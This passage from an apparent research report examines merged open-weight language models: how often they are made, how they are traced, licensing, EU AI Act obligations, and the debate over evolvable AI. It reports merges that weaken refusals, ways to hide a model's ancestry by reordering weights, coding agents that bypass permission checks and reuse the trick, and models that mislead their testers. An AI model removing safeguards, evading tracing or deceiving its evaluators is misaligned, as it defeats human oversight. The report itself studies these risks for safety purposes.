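Hugging Face has grown considerably since Laufer and colleagues collected their data. Its spring review (Hugging Face, 2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. Its summer report, as summarised by the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), counted 2.96 million public model repositories, up from 2.43 million seven months earlier, an increase of roughly 2,500 a day. The total had passed 3 million by the end of November, according to another Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

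Alibaba's Qwen models have become the most common starting point. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in the spring. Constellation Research quotes the summer report's figure of 151,448, with 180 to 210 new derivatives each day. The autumn figure was more than 170,000.

These totals depend heavily on what counts as a derivative. In the spring, including every model with Qwen in its tags raised the number of Qwen derivatives from 113,000 to over 200,000. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August, about twice Hugging Face's figure that month.

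The spring review mentions merging as one way of building on a model but does not count merges separately. If fine-tuned versions, compressed copies and merges are all counted in one total, growth in derivatives is weak evidence of whether merging is becoming more common.

The number of repositories also overstates use. By the summer, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads in total, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. Most merged models probably have few users too, unless merging makes a model unusually popular. But a model with few downloads can still influence a lineage, because someone needs to download it only once to use it as a parent.

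People who adapt models have gained influence. Independent developers accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025, according to Hugging Face's spring review. Many of them compress or adapt other people's models and publish the results. Users often get a model through them rather than directly from its original developer, and may receive a version that the original developer never examined.

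### Merges among uncensored models

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examines this layer of intermediaries for models without safeguards. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published. They found 17,727 candidate repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026. They used OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to sort the candidates and reject irrelevant ones, about 30% of the total, which left 12,360.

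| Type of repository | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed copies of uncensored models | 8,164 | 66.1% |
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 | 28.1% |
| Merges | 547 | 4.4% |
| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 | 1.4% |

Most of the "originals" are altered versions of models that large companies released with their refusals intact. Originals outnumbered merges by more than six to one, so most people who wanted an uncensored model evidently did not get it by merging.

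The 4.4% figure is low partly because there are so many copies. Merges made up about one in seven of the models that remained after excluding copies and datasets. Even this share may be too low, because each model was counted in only one category. A compressed copy of an uncensored merge was probably counted in the first row of the table, and a merge that someone later altered to remove its refusals could have been counted in the second.

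Some of these merges bear directly on the worry about control. 10a Labs says that people blend uncensored models with others to improve abilities such as reasoning, so a model without refusals could gain skills that somebody else trained. The count does not measure how often this works, because the researchers classified repositories without testing the models. Experiments on safeguards show that the outcome depends on the parent models and their weights. An earlier survey by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, tested uncensored models and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

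The merges most often involved Llama and Mistral models. This may mean that merging was more popular early in the period, before Qwen became common. The share of new uploads in the study that were based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to more than half by mid-2025.

The number of original uncensored models published each month has also risen, from about 89 before November 2025 to about 338 afterwards, as automation made them easier to produce. People therefore have less need to merge models just to remove refusals, but those who do want to merge have many more uncensored parent models to choose from.

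### Why copies keep a model available

Compressed models can run on home computers, so people have a practical reason to make compressed copies of an uncensored model as soon as it appears. Originals in the 10a Labs data had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, but the number varied widely. Other people made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine per original.

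The people who make uncensored models and the people who copy them are mostly different. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the producers also published copies. Redistributors copy whatever producers have made public, apparently without coordinating with them, and some accept requests from users. If Hugging Face deletes an original, copies can remain under other accounts. Some copies are also in repositories Hugging Face does not run, and people may have saved others on their own machines.

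Copying is much more concentrated than production. Three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies, while 61% of producers published only one uncensored model. One of the three accounts had 936 copies, about a ninth of the total. The account and its models have since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs stresses that other copies of those models still circulate. The case suggests that removing a few large accounts would reduce availability on the site more than pursuing hundreds of small producers.

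Copies also affect which models people build into software. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. The researchers classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious, with purposes such as fraud. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. This growth began while ready-to-run copies were becoming easier to install, before the jump in original uncensored models.

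Publishing a merged model is probably not enough to get it widely used. Even a capable one may stay obscure if nobody compresses or packages it. If redistributors copy a merged model, it can remain available after its maker deletes it, though the copies may carry even less information about its parent models.

### What the counts miss

Family trees of models can include only the parents that uploaders name. An earlier survey cited by *modelDNA* (2026) found that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face had no documented parentage. Some of those models are originals, so the share with missing parents is lower, but nobody can tell how much lower from the records alone. Hugging Face has asked volunteers to help fill the gaps. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026), which maps lineages up to February 2026, combines several fields from each record because any one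 of them may be incomplete.

Missing information affects merges more than fine-tuned models. If an uploader names only one of four parents, the merge looks like an ordinary derivative and the other three parents go unrecorded. Even a careful uploader may be unable to link to a parent that is no longer on the site. Tests that compare weights can recover some of these links, but the large surveys of the repository relied on records.

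Many merges never reach a public repository. A hobbyist can merge two models on a laptop and keep the result private, and companies such as Cohere merge specialist models in-house. 10a Labs also did not include private repositories or Chinese platforms such as ModelScope, so its totals cover uncensored models on only one site.

The classification is also uncertain, because GPT-5 sorted each repository only once and the researchers did not check its decisions against human judgement or measure its error rate. Small errors matter most for the smallest categories. If GPT-5 had mistaken just 3% of the compressed copies for merges, nearly half of the 547 reported merges would actually be compressed copies, while the true number of copies would be only slightly higher than reported. GPT-5 could also have missed a similar number of merges by labelling them as compressed copies.

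The keyword search also misses models that lost their refusals in a merge without their makers noticing, because it finds only models advertised as lacking safeguards. If the Cardiff clinic unknowingly used a medical parent model with weakened refusals and uploaded the result as a Welsh medical assistant, its name and description would not match the search, and the count would omit it.

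## Tracing, restricting and withdrawing merged models

Researchers can find merged models whose descriptions don't mention their parents or their weakened refusals only by examining the models themselves. They can compare models' answers or their weights. Both methods can show that two models are related, but identifying every parent of a merge is harder.

### Inferring ancestry from answers

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a measure from population genetics. They treat each model as a population, each prompt as a gene and each possible continuation as an allele, which is one of the variants a gene can have. Their program cuts off lines of mathematics or code partway through and asks each model to continue them. The similarity of two models is

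$$S=\frac{\sum_g\sum_a P_1(a|g)\,P_2(a|g)}{\sqrt{\big(\sum_g\sum_a P_1(a|g)^2\big)\big(\sum_g\sum_a P_2(a|g)^2\big)}}$$

where $P(a|g)$ is the share of a model's attempts at prompt $g$ that produce continuation $a$. Two models that never give the same continuation score 0, and two with identical habits score 1. The distance between them is $-\log S$. Yax and colleagues settled on 128 prompts with 32 attempts at each, or 4,096 short queries per model. A standard biological algorithm called neighbour joining then turns the distances into a tree.

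The method sorted most of 111 open and 45 closed models into their known families. Yax and colleagues also tried it on five descendants of Mistral 7B whose makers had disclosed their ancestry. With mathematics prompts, it recovered the family tree exactly. With code prompts, it got the branches right but put the root in the wrong place. Similar training data can make models look related when they aren't. The method placed OPT, Pythia and a small Falcon model close together even though they come from different developers, probably because all three were trained on versions of the same collection of web pages.

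*LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares the meaning of whole answers instead of their first few characters or words. Each model answers 600 prompts, and a separate language model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A random projection then compresses each model's lists into one short list, called the model's DNA. The projection roughly preserves distances, so models that give similar answers have similar DNA.

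They trained a classifier to tell related pairs of models from unrelated ones. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 74% for a classifier based on PhyloLM. It would rank a randomly chosen related pair above a randomly chosen unrelated pair 99.2% of the time, compared with 78.8% for PhyloLM.

These figures come from only 83 related pairs and 83 random ones, with a fifth of them held back for each test. The 305 models came from 153 organisations, so most random pairs probably had little in common. Telling a model's parent from its sibling is much harder, and this test doesn't measure it.

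### Why a tree loses a parent

Both methods produce trees, in which the clinic's merged model can join at only one point. If it joins either the medical or the Welsh branch, it appears to have no parent on the other. If it joins at the base, it looks like a third model trained separately.

Biologists have the same difficulty with hybrids and now use networks instead, as *Evolving view on phylogenetic networks* (2026) describes. *Adapting cluster graphs for inference of continuous trait evolution on phylogenetic networks* (2025) defines a version in which each parent of a hybrid has an inheritance weight, the proportion of the hybrid's genome that came from that parent. The weights add up to one, so an equal merge of two models would give each parent a weight of 0.5.

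Surveys of model repositories often simplify ancestry into a tree, which gives each merge only one parent. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) keeps only the most-downloaded parent of each merge. This stops a merge with four parents from being counted four times, but it would hide a flaw inherited from a less popular parent. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) notes that methods for reconstructing ancestry often assume a single parent too. Losing track of ancestry is especially harmful for merges because, the paper estimates, merged language models have 30% more influence than their unmerged siblings, as measured by their descendants' downloads.

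### Recovering the recipe from the weights

The most direct evidence about a merge's parents comes from its weights. *modelDNA*, a free tool from July 2026, samples about half a million weights from each type of weight table in each layer. It uses the same positions in every model of the same shape. Sampling a 7-billion-parameter model takes around two minutes and requires reading 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes.

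Most merging methods combine weights position by position, so the merged model's sample is approximately the same mixture as the full model:

$$y\approx\sum_i\alpha_i x_i,\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

Here $y$ is the merged model's sample, $x_i$ is the sample from candidate parent $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is that parent's share. In the earlier example, the first two weights were 0.8 and -0.1 in the medical model, -0.5 and 0.6 in the Welsh one, and 0.15 and 0.25 in their average. If the unknown shares are $a$ and $b$, then $0.8a-0.5b=0.15$ and $-0.1a+0.6b=0.25$, and the only solution is $a=b=0.5$.

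Real variants of one base have almost identical weights, which makes their shares hard to separate. The tool therefore subtracts the base from every sample, leaving the task vectors, which usually point in very different directions.

The tool's makers tested it on merges with published recipes. In NeuralPipe-7B, the parents' shares vary from layer to layer. The shares the tool recovered correlated with the published ones at 0.999 in the attention layers and 0.970 in the feed-forward layers. Monarch-7B is a DARE and TIES merge of three parents with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, for which the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

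Even so, the tool labelled Monarch-7B "ambiguous" rather than a merge. It calls a model a merge only if a mixture of parents removes at least 30% of the error left by the best single parent, and here the mixture removed only 22%. An ordinary fine-tuned model can reach about 25% by chance, because adding any close relative to the calculation improves the fit slightly. The strict threshold protects people from false accusations, but it also means that the tool can recover a merge's recipe without confirming that the model is a merge.

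The user also has to supply the right candidates. In a third test, the tool correctly traced AlphaMonarch-7B entirely to Monarch-7B when Monarch-7B was on the list. When Monarch-7B was missing, the tool spread the shares over older ancestors and gave one grandparent 44%. Its automatic scan doesn't solve this, because it flags a merge only when the parents belong to different families, and most merges combine models from the same family. The tool is therefore better at checking a suspected parent than at finding an unknown one.

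Other recent tests are more reliable at showing that models are related than at identifying a model's exact parents. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) run 200 texts through each model and record how much each layer changes the model's internal representation. On this measure, related pairs scored above 0.5 and unrelated pairs below it in all 770 comparisons. An earlier method, REEF, labelled every unrelated pair as related at the same threshold.

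Tang and colleagues also tested Akiba and colleagues' Japanese mathematics merge. Each of its three parents scored between 0.80 and 0.81. But all three descend from Mistral 7B, and the comparison did not include Mistral descendants that were not used in the merge, which might have scored just as high. The test therefore places the merge in the right family but does not show that the method can identify its parents.

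*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a method that uses only the weights to distinguish a model's descendants from independently trained models. The method also distinguishes descendants from distilled models, which imitate another model's answers but do not inherit its weights. It correctly classified ten public models as related or unrelated to Llama 2, but it too tests only whether two models are related.

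Someone who wants to hide a model's ancestry can reorder its hidden units, which moves the weights without changing the model's answers. This defeats most of modelDNA's measures, including the one that recovers recipes. The methods of Tang and colleagues and of Thakur and Khoury still work after reordering. Tang and colleagues also trained models to evade their test. These models evaded it on texts the attacker knew but remained recognisable on texts the researchers had kept secret.

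Tracing could help a repository withdraw models more thoroughly. At two minutes per model, one computer would need about eleven years to sample three million models, but a thousand computers would need about four days. The samples would take up roughly 4.5 terabytes. If a parent model later proved dangerous, the repository could compare it with every sample and review the closest matches, including compressed copies in common formats. This would not cover copies on other sites or private machines.

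### Marks that developers plant before release

Before publishing a model, developers can also make it easier to trace. A text watermark makes a model slightly favour certain words, chosen with a secret key, so that the developer can later recognise its output. The developer of a closed model can add the watermark as the model writes, but in an open-weight model it has to be part of the weights, where a merge can dilute it.

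Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, measured how well watermarks survive merging. With GaussMark, an existing watermarking method, a detector recognised about 89% of the watermarked model's texts. After an equal merge with an unwatermarked model, it recognised about 34% of the merged model's texts. In both cases the detector was set to flag 1% of ordinary text by mistake.

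They then trained a watermark to withstand merging. At each training step, they temporarily mix the model with its unwatermarked original in random proportions, then adjust the model so that the mixture still produces the watermark. For SLERP merges, this method raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points over standard training, and by up to 51. The method made almost no difference to detection before merging. The watermark also survived repeated merging, although they tested only short chains of merges.

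A watermark can link text to a model family without access to the weights. But every descendant of a watermarked base may carry the same mark, so it would not identify which merge produced a particular text.

Developers can also plant an ownership fingerprint, an unusual prompt that triggers a prearranged answer. *DNF* (2026) found that one kind had largely disappeared once the fingerprinted model's share of a merge fell to half, while another kind, based on rare pieces of text, survived. Neither watermarks nor fingerprints help with models that people have already downloaded without them.

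### When the parents have different licences

Merging usually requires a shared base, so the parents normally start under the same developer's licence. Conflicts arise when the people who fine-tune that base add different conditions. Some combinations of conditions are easy to satisfy. If the medical model forbids commercial use and the Welsh model allows any use with attribution, the clinic can publish a non-commercial merge that credits both.

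Other combinations of licences leave no lawful way to publish the merged model without permission from one of the makers. Suppose the medical model has a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use, while the Welsh model has one that requires adapted versions to carry the same licence without further restrictions. If the merge counts as an adaptation of both, the clinic has to keep the commercial ban to satisfy the first licence and omit it to satisfy the second. Whether copyright protects model weights is also uncertain, which makes such conditions harder to enforce.

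The clinic may not discover the conflict. According to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, only 8% of models on Hugging Face include licence details. A missing licence can be guessed from related models, and choosing the most common licence among a model's siblings was right 85% of the time, compared with 49% for the most common licence overall. For a merge, though, the two parents' siblings may have different licences, and a guess gives the clinic no legal permission.

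Licences mainly restrain organisations that want to follow the rules, such as hospitals and companies. A rights holder can still ask a repository to withdraw a merge that breaks the licence. The rights holder first has to show that the merge contains its model, and the methods for tracing weights could provide that evidence.

### Who is responsible for a merge under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models, among other duties. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also assess and reduce those risks. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that on August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

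Under the Act, modifying a model can produce a new one, but Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* points out that the Act does not specify when the modifier takes on a provider's duties. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, the main test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

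The guidelines also generally presume a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original model. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the modifier cannot find or estimate the original figure, the threshold becomes a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for other general-purpose models.

Merging uses far less compute than either threshold. Averaging two models with 7 billion parameters takes about 20 billion operations, more than a trillion times below the lower threshold. Even an evolutionary search that tested 1,000 candidates on 1,000 problems, with answers of about 500 tokens, would use around $10^{19}$ operations. If all of that counted as training, the total would still be thousands of times below the lower threshold.

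Whether a merge can still make someone a provider depends on how strictly the Commission applies the threshold. The law firm CMS's guide *General-purpose AI models* calls the threshold an indicative rule of thumb and treats significant change as the real test. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) also describes a case-by-case assessment. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" the modification takes more than a third of the computing used for the original model.

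Suppose someone merged a capable model with an uncensored one and the result gave much more help with building weapons. On the broader reading, this could be a significant change in systemic risk, so the person who made the merge could become a provider, though they would not on the FAQ's reading. The base model's developer would still have duties for the original model but doesn't control what others merge with it.

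The broader reading makes more sense for merges. Computing power is a reasonable rough measure of how much fine-tuning can change a model, because each new skill requires more training. A merge reuses training that other people have already done, so the computing power it uses is almost useless as a measure of how much it changes the model. Even under this reading, regulators would have to find the merge and identify the person who made it before they could enforce anything.

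### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also keep hazardous knowledge out of the base model by removing documents about subjects such as weapons from the data before pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. A model trained on well-filtered data has much less dangerous knowledge to reveal than one that was only trained to refuse requests, which may still contain that knowledge.

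Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, describe evidence that filtering protects open-weight models more robustly than methods applied after pretraining. Unlearning, one of these later methods, tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, but studies have reversed it by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Trained refusals are also vulnerable to fine-tuning. Teaching a filtered model a subject it never learned should take more work than reactivating knowledge it already has.

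Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better against complex tasks, such as weapons development, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Training datasets are so large that developers can't be sure they have removed all the harmful material. Some knowledge also has legitimate uses, so filtering out what helps with cyberattacks could make a model worse at ordinary programming.

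This evidence concerns fine-tuning, but the arithmetic of merging suggests that a merge would be unlikely to restore filtered knowledge if every parent comes from the same filtered base and nobody has taught any of them the missing subject. Their task vectors would contain little of that knowledge to combine, although merging could still weaken refusals. Filtering is therefore harder to undo by merging than refusal training is, because uncensored parents are easy to find, while a parent that has learned a hazardous subject on top of a filtered base exists only if someone has trained it. Once someone has published such a parent, others could easily merge its knowledge into further models.

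Many unfiltered models from other lineages probably have the knowledge that the filtered model lacks, but most could not be merged with it because they come from a different base and often have a different design. If a developer published filtered and unfiltered versions that shared most of their pretraining, their weights might correspond closely enough to merge. Someone with an incompatible unfiltered model could instead use it to write training examples for the filtered one, or run the two models side by side.

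## Arguments over whether AI lineages could evolve beyond control

Methods for tracing, restricting and withdrawing models assume that people choose which models to copy. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned that this could change. *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* describes AI systems that undergo Darwinian evolution and could become dangerous long before they surpass human intelligence. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people still breed AI systems much as they breed dogs. He published a shorter version, *Domesticated, not feral*, in the same journal as *Evolvable AI*, and both sides have since replied again. The exchange mentions merging only briefly, but merging affects several of the arguments.

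### Who acts at each step

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals must vary, offspring must inherit some of the differences, and some individuals must leave more offspring than others. Dog breeds meet these conditions as well as wild wolves do, so meeting them does not show whether anyone controls how a population evolves.

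People create most of the variation among open-weight models by fine-tuning them. They choose training data to produce a trait they want, whereas biological mutations arise whether or not they help the organism. Fine-tuning also has unintended side effects, such as making a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A copied model has exactly the same weights as the original, and a person normally starts the copying.

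Users determine which models spread through what they download, compress and recommend. A small share of repositories accounts for nearly all downloads. Nobody plans this overall result, but a person, or software that a person set up, starts nearly every download.

Evolution doesn't require recombination, but with it, traits that arose in separate lineages combine faster. Suppose people have fine-tuned 10,000 models from one base, and that one in 1,000 has exceptional chemistry knowledge and, independently, one in 1,000 no longer refuses harmful requests. About ten models would have each trait, but there would be only about a 1% chance that any model had both. There would be about 100 ways to pair a model that has one trait with a model that has the other, and merging any of these pairs could produce a model with both.

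The chance of a dangerous merge depends heavily on who or what picks the parent models. The 10,000 models form about 50 million pairs, so a program that merged pairs at random would need about 500,000 attempts to hit one of the 100 dangerous pairs. A person who read the models' descriptions might find one in an afternoon. Merging a dangerous pair could still lose either trait.

*Evolvable AI* recommends treating adapters, fine-tuned models and merges as genetic material, according to Rana and Singh's *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026). Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) explains its comparison with bacteria, which can take in genes from other lineages. A bacterium can gain one ability this way without mixing its whole genome with another's, much as someone can add a single task vector to a model. But bacteria can take genes from distant relatives, while merging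 rarely works between models with different base models.

### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI* contrasts a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control which systems reproduce, with an ecosystem scenario, in which systems copy themselves and succeed by competing for resources instead of by meeting a human goal. An example of the ecosystem scenario is Tierra, in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Tierra produced parasites, parasites of parasites and arms races, though only inside a closed environment.

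Boudry accepts the distinction. He and the philosopher Simon Friederich had already made a similar one between domesticated AI and feral AI, which would reproduce in the open without human supervision. He also agrees that blind natural selection could produce selfish and aggressive software, but he disputes how close current AI is to that point.

The two sides disagree, for example, about the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks an agent, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on programming problems. This process improves the system's own ability to write code. *Evolvable AI* treats the process as a move towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the tests, which largely determine which agents produce offspring.

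By that standard, evolutionary searches for better merges also count as breeding. In M2N2, models compete for credit on each question, so a model's fitness depends on its rivals, but the researchers still chose the questions and could stop the program.

*Evolvable AI* argues that people may also lose control of AI that they breed selectively. Its reasoning is that farmers select for traits, such as the taste of milk, that have no effect on who is in charge, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which narrows the cognitive gap that lets people control it. Boudry responds that chess programs now far surpass any grandmaster and are no harder to control than they were decades ago.

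The chess example supports his claim that ability alone doesn't create a drive to dominate. It is less reassuring about control in general, because a chess program can only choose moves. An agent that gets better at programming may also get better at finding security flaws, whatever its task.

### Many breeders, one pool of models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can also breed new variants from it. In a passage that Boudry quotes, *Evolvable AI* concludes that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", because copying and changing such models is cheap, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which variants succeed.

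Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people with different preferences produced medieval crops and dog breeds, often without a conscious plan, and he does not consider that blind selection. He adds that varied preferences make it less likely that all lineages will converge on one dangerous type.

Merging weakens that reassurance. Dog breeds stay distinct because breeders keep them apart, but anyone can combine variants of an open-weight model. One person might train a model in chemistry for a laboratory, another might remove a model's refusals to write violent fiction, and a third could merge the two. Varied breeding makes it less likely that every model becomes dangerous, but it also gives someone who wants a dangerous model more models to merge. Judging by the 10a Labs count, merging seems to be a minor route to uncensored models so far.

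People can also spread traits they never noticed. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* defines domestication as control over reproduction and calls house cats only partly domesticated, because most roam and choose their own mates. Someone who merges models does choose the parents, but may test for very few of the traits those models pass on, which can include weakened refusals.

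*Evolvable AI* also argues that safe behaviour at release may not last. A company may select for docility, but platforms may then favour models that hold users' attention, and attackers may favour models that are good at attacks. Boudry accepts this but calls it breeding by people with bad aims and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive. He therefore sees no point in calling the models selfish.

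This is a good objection to the word "selfish", but it doesn't make the models easier to control. A regulator who cannot find or withdraw a lineage has much the same problem whether it arose from malice or blind selection.

### Selecting for one trait and getting another

Breeders sometimes get traits they didn't select for. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested this with markets of 20 AI agents. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions for how a model should behave. In each of 25 rounds, every agent did a calculation with five-digit numbers.

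Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units, while in the other mistakes were free but every token an agent wrote cost one unit. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new one that received a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a third condition, the program removed and copied agents at random.

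| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the token market, an agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units each round and went bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that wrote fewer than 100 made a profit. The surviving prompts told agents to give no reasoning, and without written reasoning the model usually got the answer wrong, although no rule rewarded wrong answers. The agents could not have planned this outcome, because they had no memory, received no feedback and did not know the payment rules.

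Accuracy also rose in the random condition, though not by a statistically significant amount, so rewording alone may have pushed the prompts towards more careful work. Selection clearly explains the fall in the token market, but perhaps only part of the rise in the accuracy market.

People wrote the market rules, so in Boudry's terms this was still breeding. The same thing can happen when people breed merged models. For example, Hammoud and colleagues ran a search that scored merges only on specialist questions, and it produced a merge less safe than any of its parents.

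Every new prompt in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiments had one parent, so there was no recombination. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, all the final agents descended from a single founder. With one parent, a harmful change can spread because it arose in the same lineage as a useful one. Crossing lineages can separate the two, so recombination could sometimes help breeders remove a fault. Recombination wouldn't help if the same mechanism caused both traits. For example, if the model needs to write out its working to multiply correctly, no mixture of prompts will make it multiply correctly without doing so.

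*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), lists selection pressures among seven factors that can lead groups of AI agents to fail. Competition can favour undesirable dispositions, agents can learn them from human data, and selection can also produce undesirable capabilities. The people who deploy and use the agents do some of the selecting, so the argument doesn't require AI that reproduces by itself. But Hammond and colleagues expect agents that adapt and act without a human involved to have a competitive advantage, which would give companies a reason to hand over more of the selecting.

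They also warn that harmless systems can acquire new capabilities or goals when they work together. Agents could therefore pool their skills without anyone merging their weights.

Ramsey and Tao titled a 2026 article *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. The agents in the token market fit that title, because they behaved as if they were guarding their money although none was pursuing its own interest. Competition for resources need not involve hostility either. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* describes the concern that an efficient self-replicating system would eventually divert energy or computing power that people need. Evidence that AI systems lack selfish drives therefore doesn't rule out harm from selection.

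### Testing, precaution and deception

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues argue that even careful breeding can go wrong because people can judge a complex AI system only by how it behaves, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model fails disastrously on one request in a million, a test with 10,000 random requests has about a 1% chance of finding the failure. The same model would fail about 116 times a month if it handled 116 million requests in that time, as T-Tech's merged model does.

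Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, agrees that breeding models without understanding how they work is a risk, but points out that breeders of animals and plants worked this way for thousands of years without understanding genes. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because a vicious dog can hurt only the people near it, while a flaw in a model is present in every copy. Merging makes testing even harder, because each merged model needs its own tests. Li and colleagues showed that merging models that each refuse most harmful requests can produce one that answers most of them.

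Müller and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They want regulators to act on the worst outcomes that experts consider possible, since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse.

Boudry objects that restricting a technology can also cause harm. He blames the precautionary principle for deaths from fossil-fuel pollution where countries rejected nuclear power, and for blindness where they blocked Golden Rice, a crop modified to provide vitamin A. He is more open to a narrower rule for catastrophic and irreversible harm. A general ban on merging would also cause harm, because it would stop the Cardiff clinic from merging models as well as people who want uncensored ones.

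The two sides disagree more sharply about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deception gives an AI system leverage over people, which it could use to gain further capabilities, possibly including replication with heritable variation. That would make an ecosystem possible. Boudry replies that current models only appear to deceive, because they imitate text by people who do. In nature, a deceiver's genes spread when the deception works, but he argues that a deployed language model's future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone.

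That argument is weaker for open-weight models. If people choose merge parents with a fixed test, a model that behaves well on the test and badly elsewhere is more likely to have descendants than one that also behaves badly on the test. So misleading the testers affects how many copies a model leaves, even if the model has no aims. Models that had memorised test answers may have spread through the Open LLM Leaderboard in this way. Boudry notes that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively, but they cannot retrain copies and merges on other people's machines.

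Attempts to control AI can also select for systems that evade control. *Evolvable AI* compares imperfect containment to antibiotics, which kill ordinary bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Boudry agrees that this would happen with self-replicating AI. A milder form of this selection does not require self-replication. When the leaderboard hid models labelled as merges, unlabelled merges stayed visible. If a repository deleted models whose descriptions identified them as uncensored, uncensored models with innocent descriptions would remain for people to build on.

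Boudry expects an arms race rather than the end of humanity. He observes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and that decades of computer viruses have not caused a truly catastrophic outcome. Computer viruses are the better precedent, because a parasite that kills its host often loses its means of spreading, while a model doesn't depend on the people it harms to survive. Boudry still supports the other side's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

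### How a failure becomes hereditary

An unsafe answer becomes an evolutionary problem only when an AI system passes it on. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, illustrate this with two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One keeps no record of it, while the other saves it as a reusable skill, earns a high score and uses it again, and a later model may learn it from that work.

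They describe one round of improvement as

$$(S_t,\,X_t)\;\xrightarrow{\;U_t\;}\;\mathcal{D}_t\;\xrightarrow{\;J_t\;}\;\Delta_t^{\star}\;\longrightarrow\;S_{t+1}$$

Here $S_t$ is the system at round $t$ and $X_t$ is the experience it draws on. An updater $U_t$ proposes a set of changes $\mathcal{D}_t$, and an evaluator $J_t$ guides the choice of one, $\Delta_t^{\star}$. Applying that change gives the next version, $S_{t+1}$. In the clinic's evolutionary search, people wrote both the updater, which is the program that proposes merge settings, and the evaluator, which is the score on Welsh medical questions. The system becomes harder to control if it rewrites its own updater or evaluator, because a blind spot in the evaluator can then grow from round to round.

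Gong and colleagues mention merging as one way unsafe behaviour can persist or move between models. Another is subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data that another model generated, even though the data doesn't visibly contain the trait. Someone who avoided merging a flawed model into their own could therefore still pass on its flaw by training their model on its answers.

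Similar failures in several descendants of a model don't prove that they inherited the flaw. Ten merged models might share a flaw because they inherited it from one parent, or because their makers later fine-tuned them on the same data. Telling these cases apart requires records of ancestry and separate tests of each descendant. If the flaw did come from a parent, removing that parent may not remove it from the descendants.

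They consider it an open question whether safeguards survive a long series of different updates. Research on merging has the same gap. Gilestro followed lineages through six generations but did not measure refusals, while the experiments that measured refusals mostly tested a single merge.

### Are merged models like invasive hybrids?

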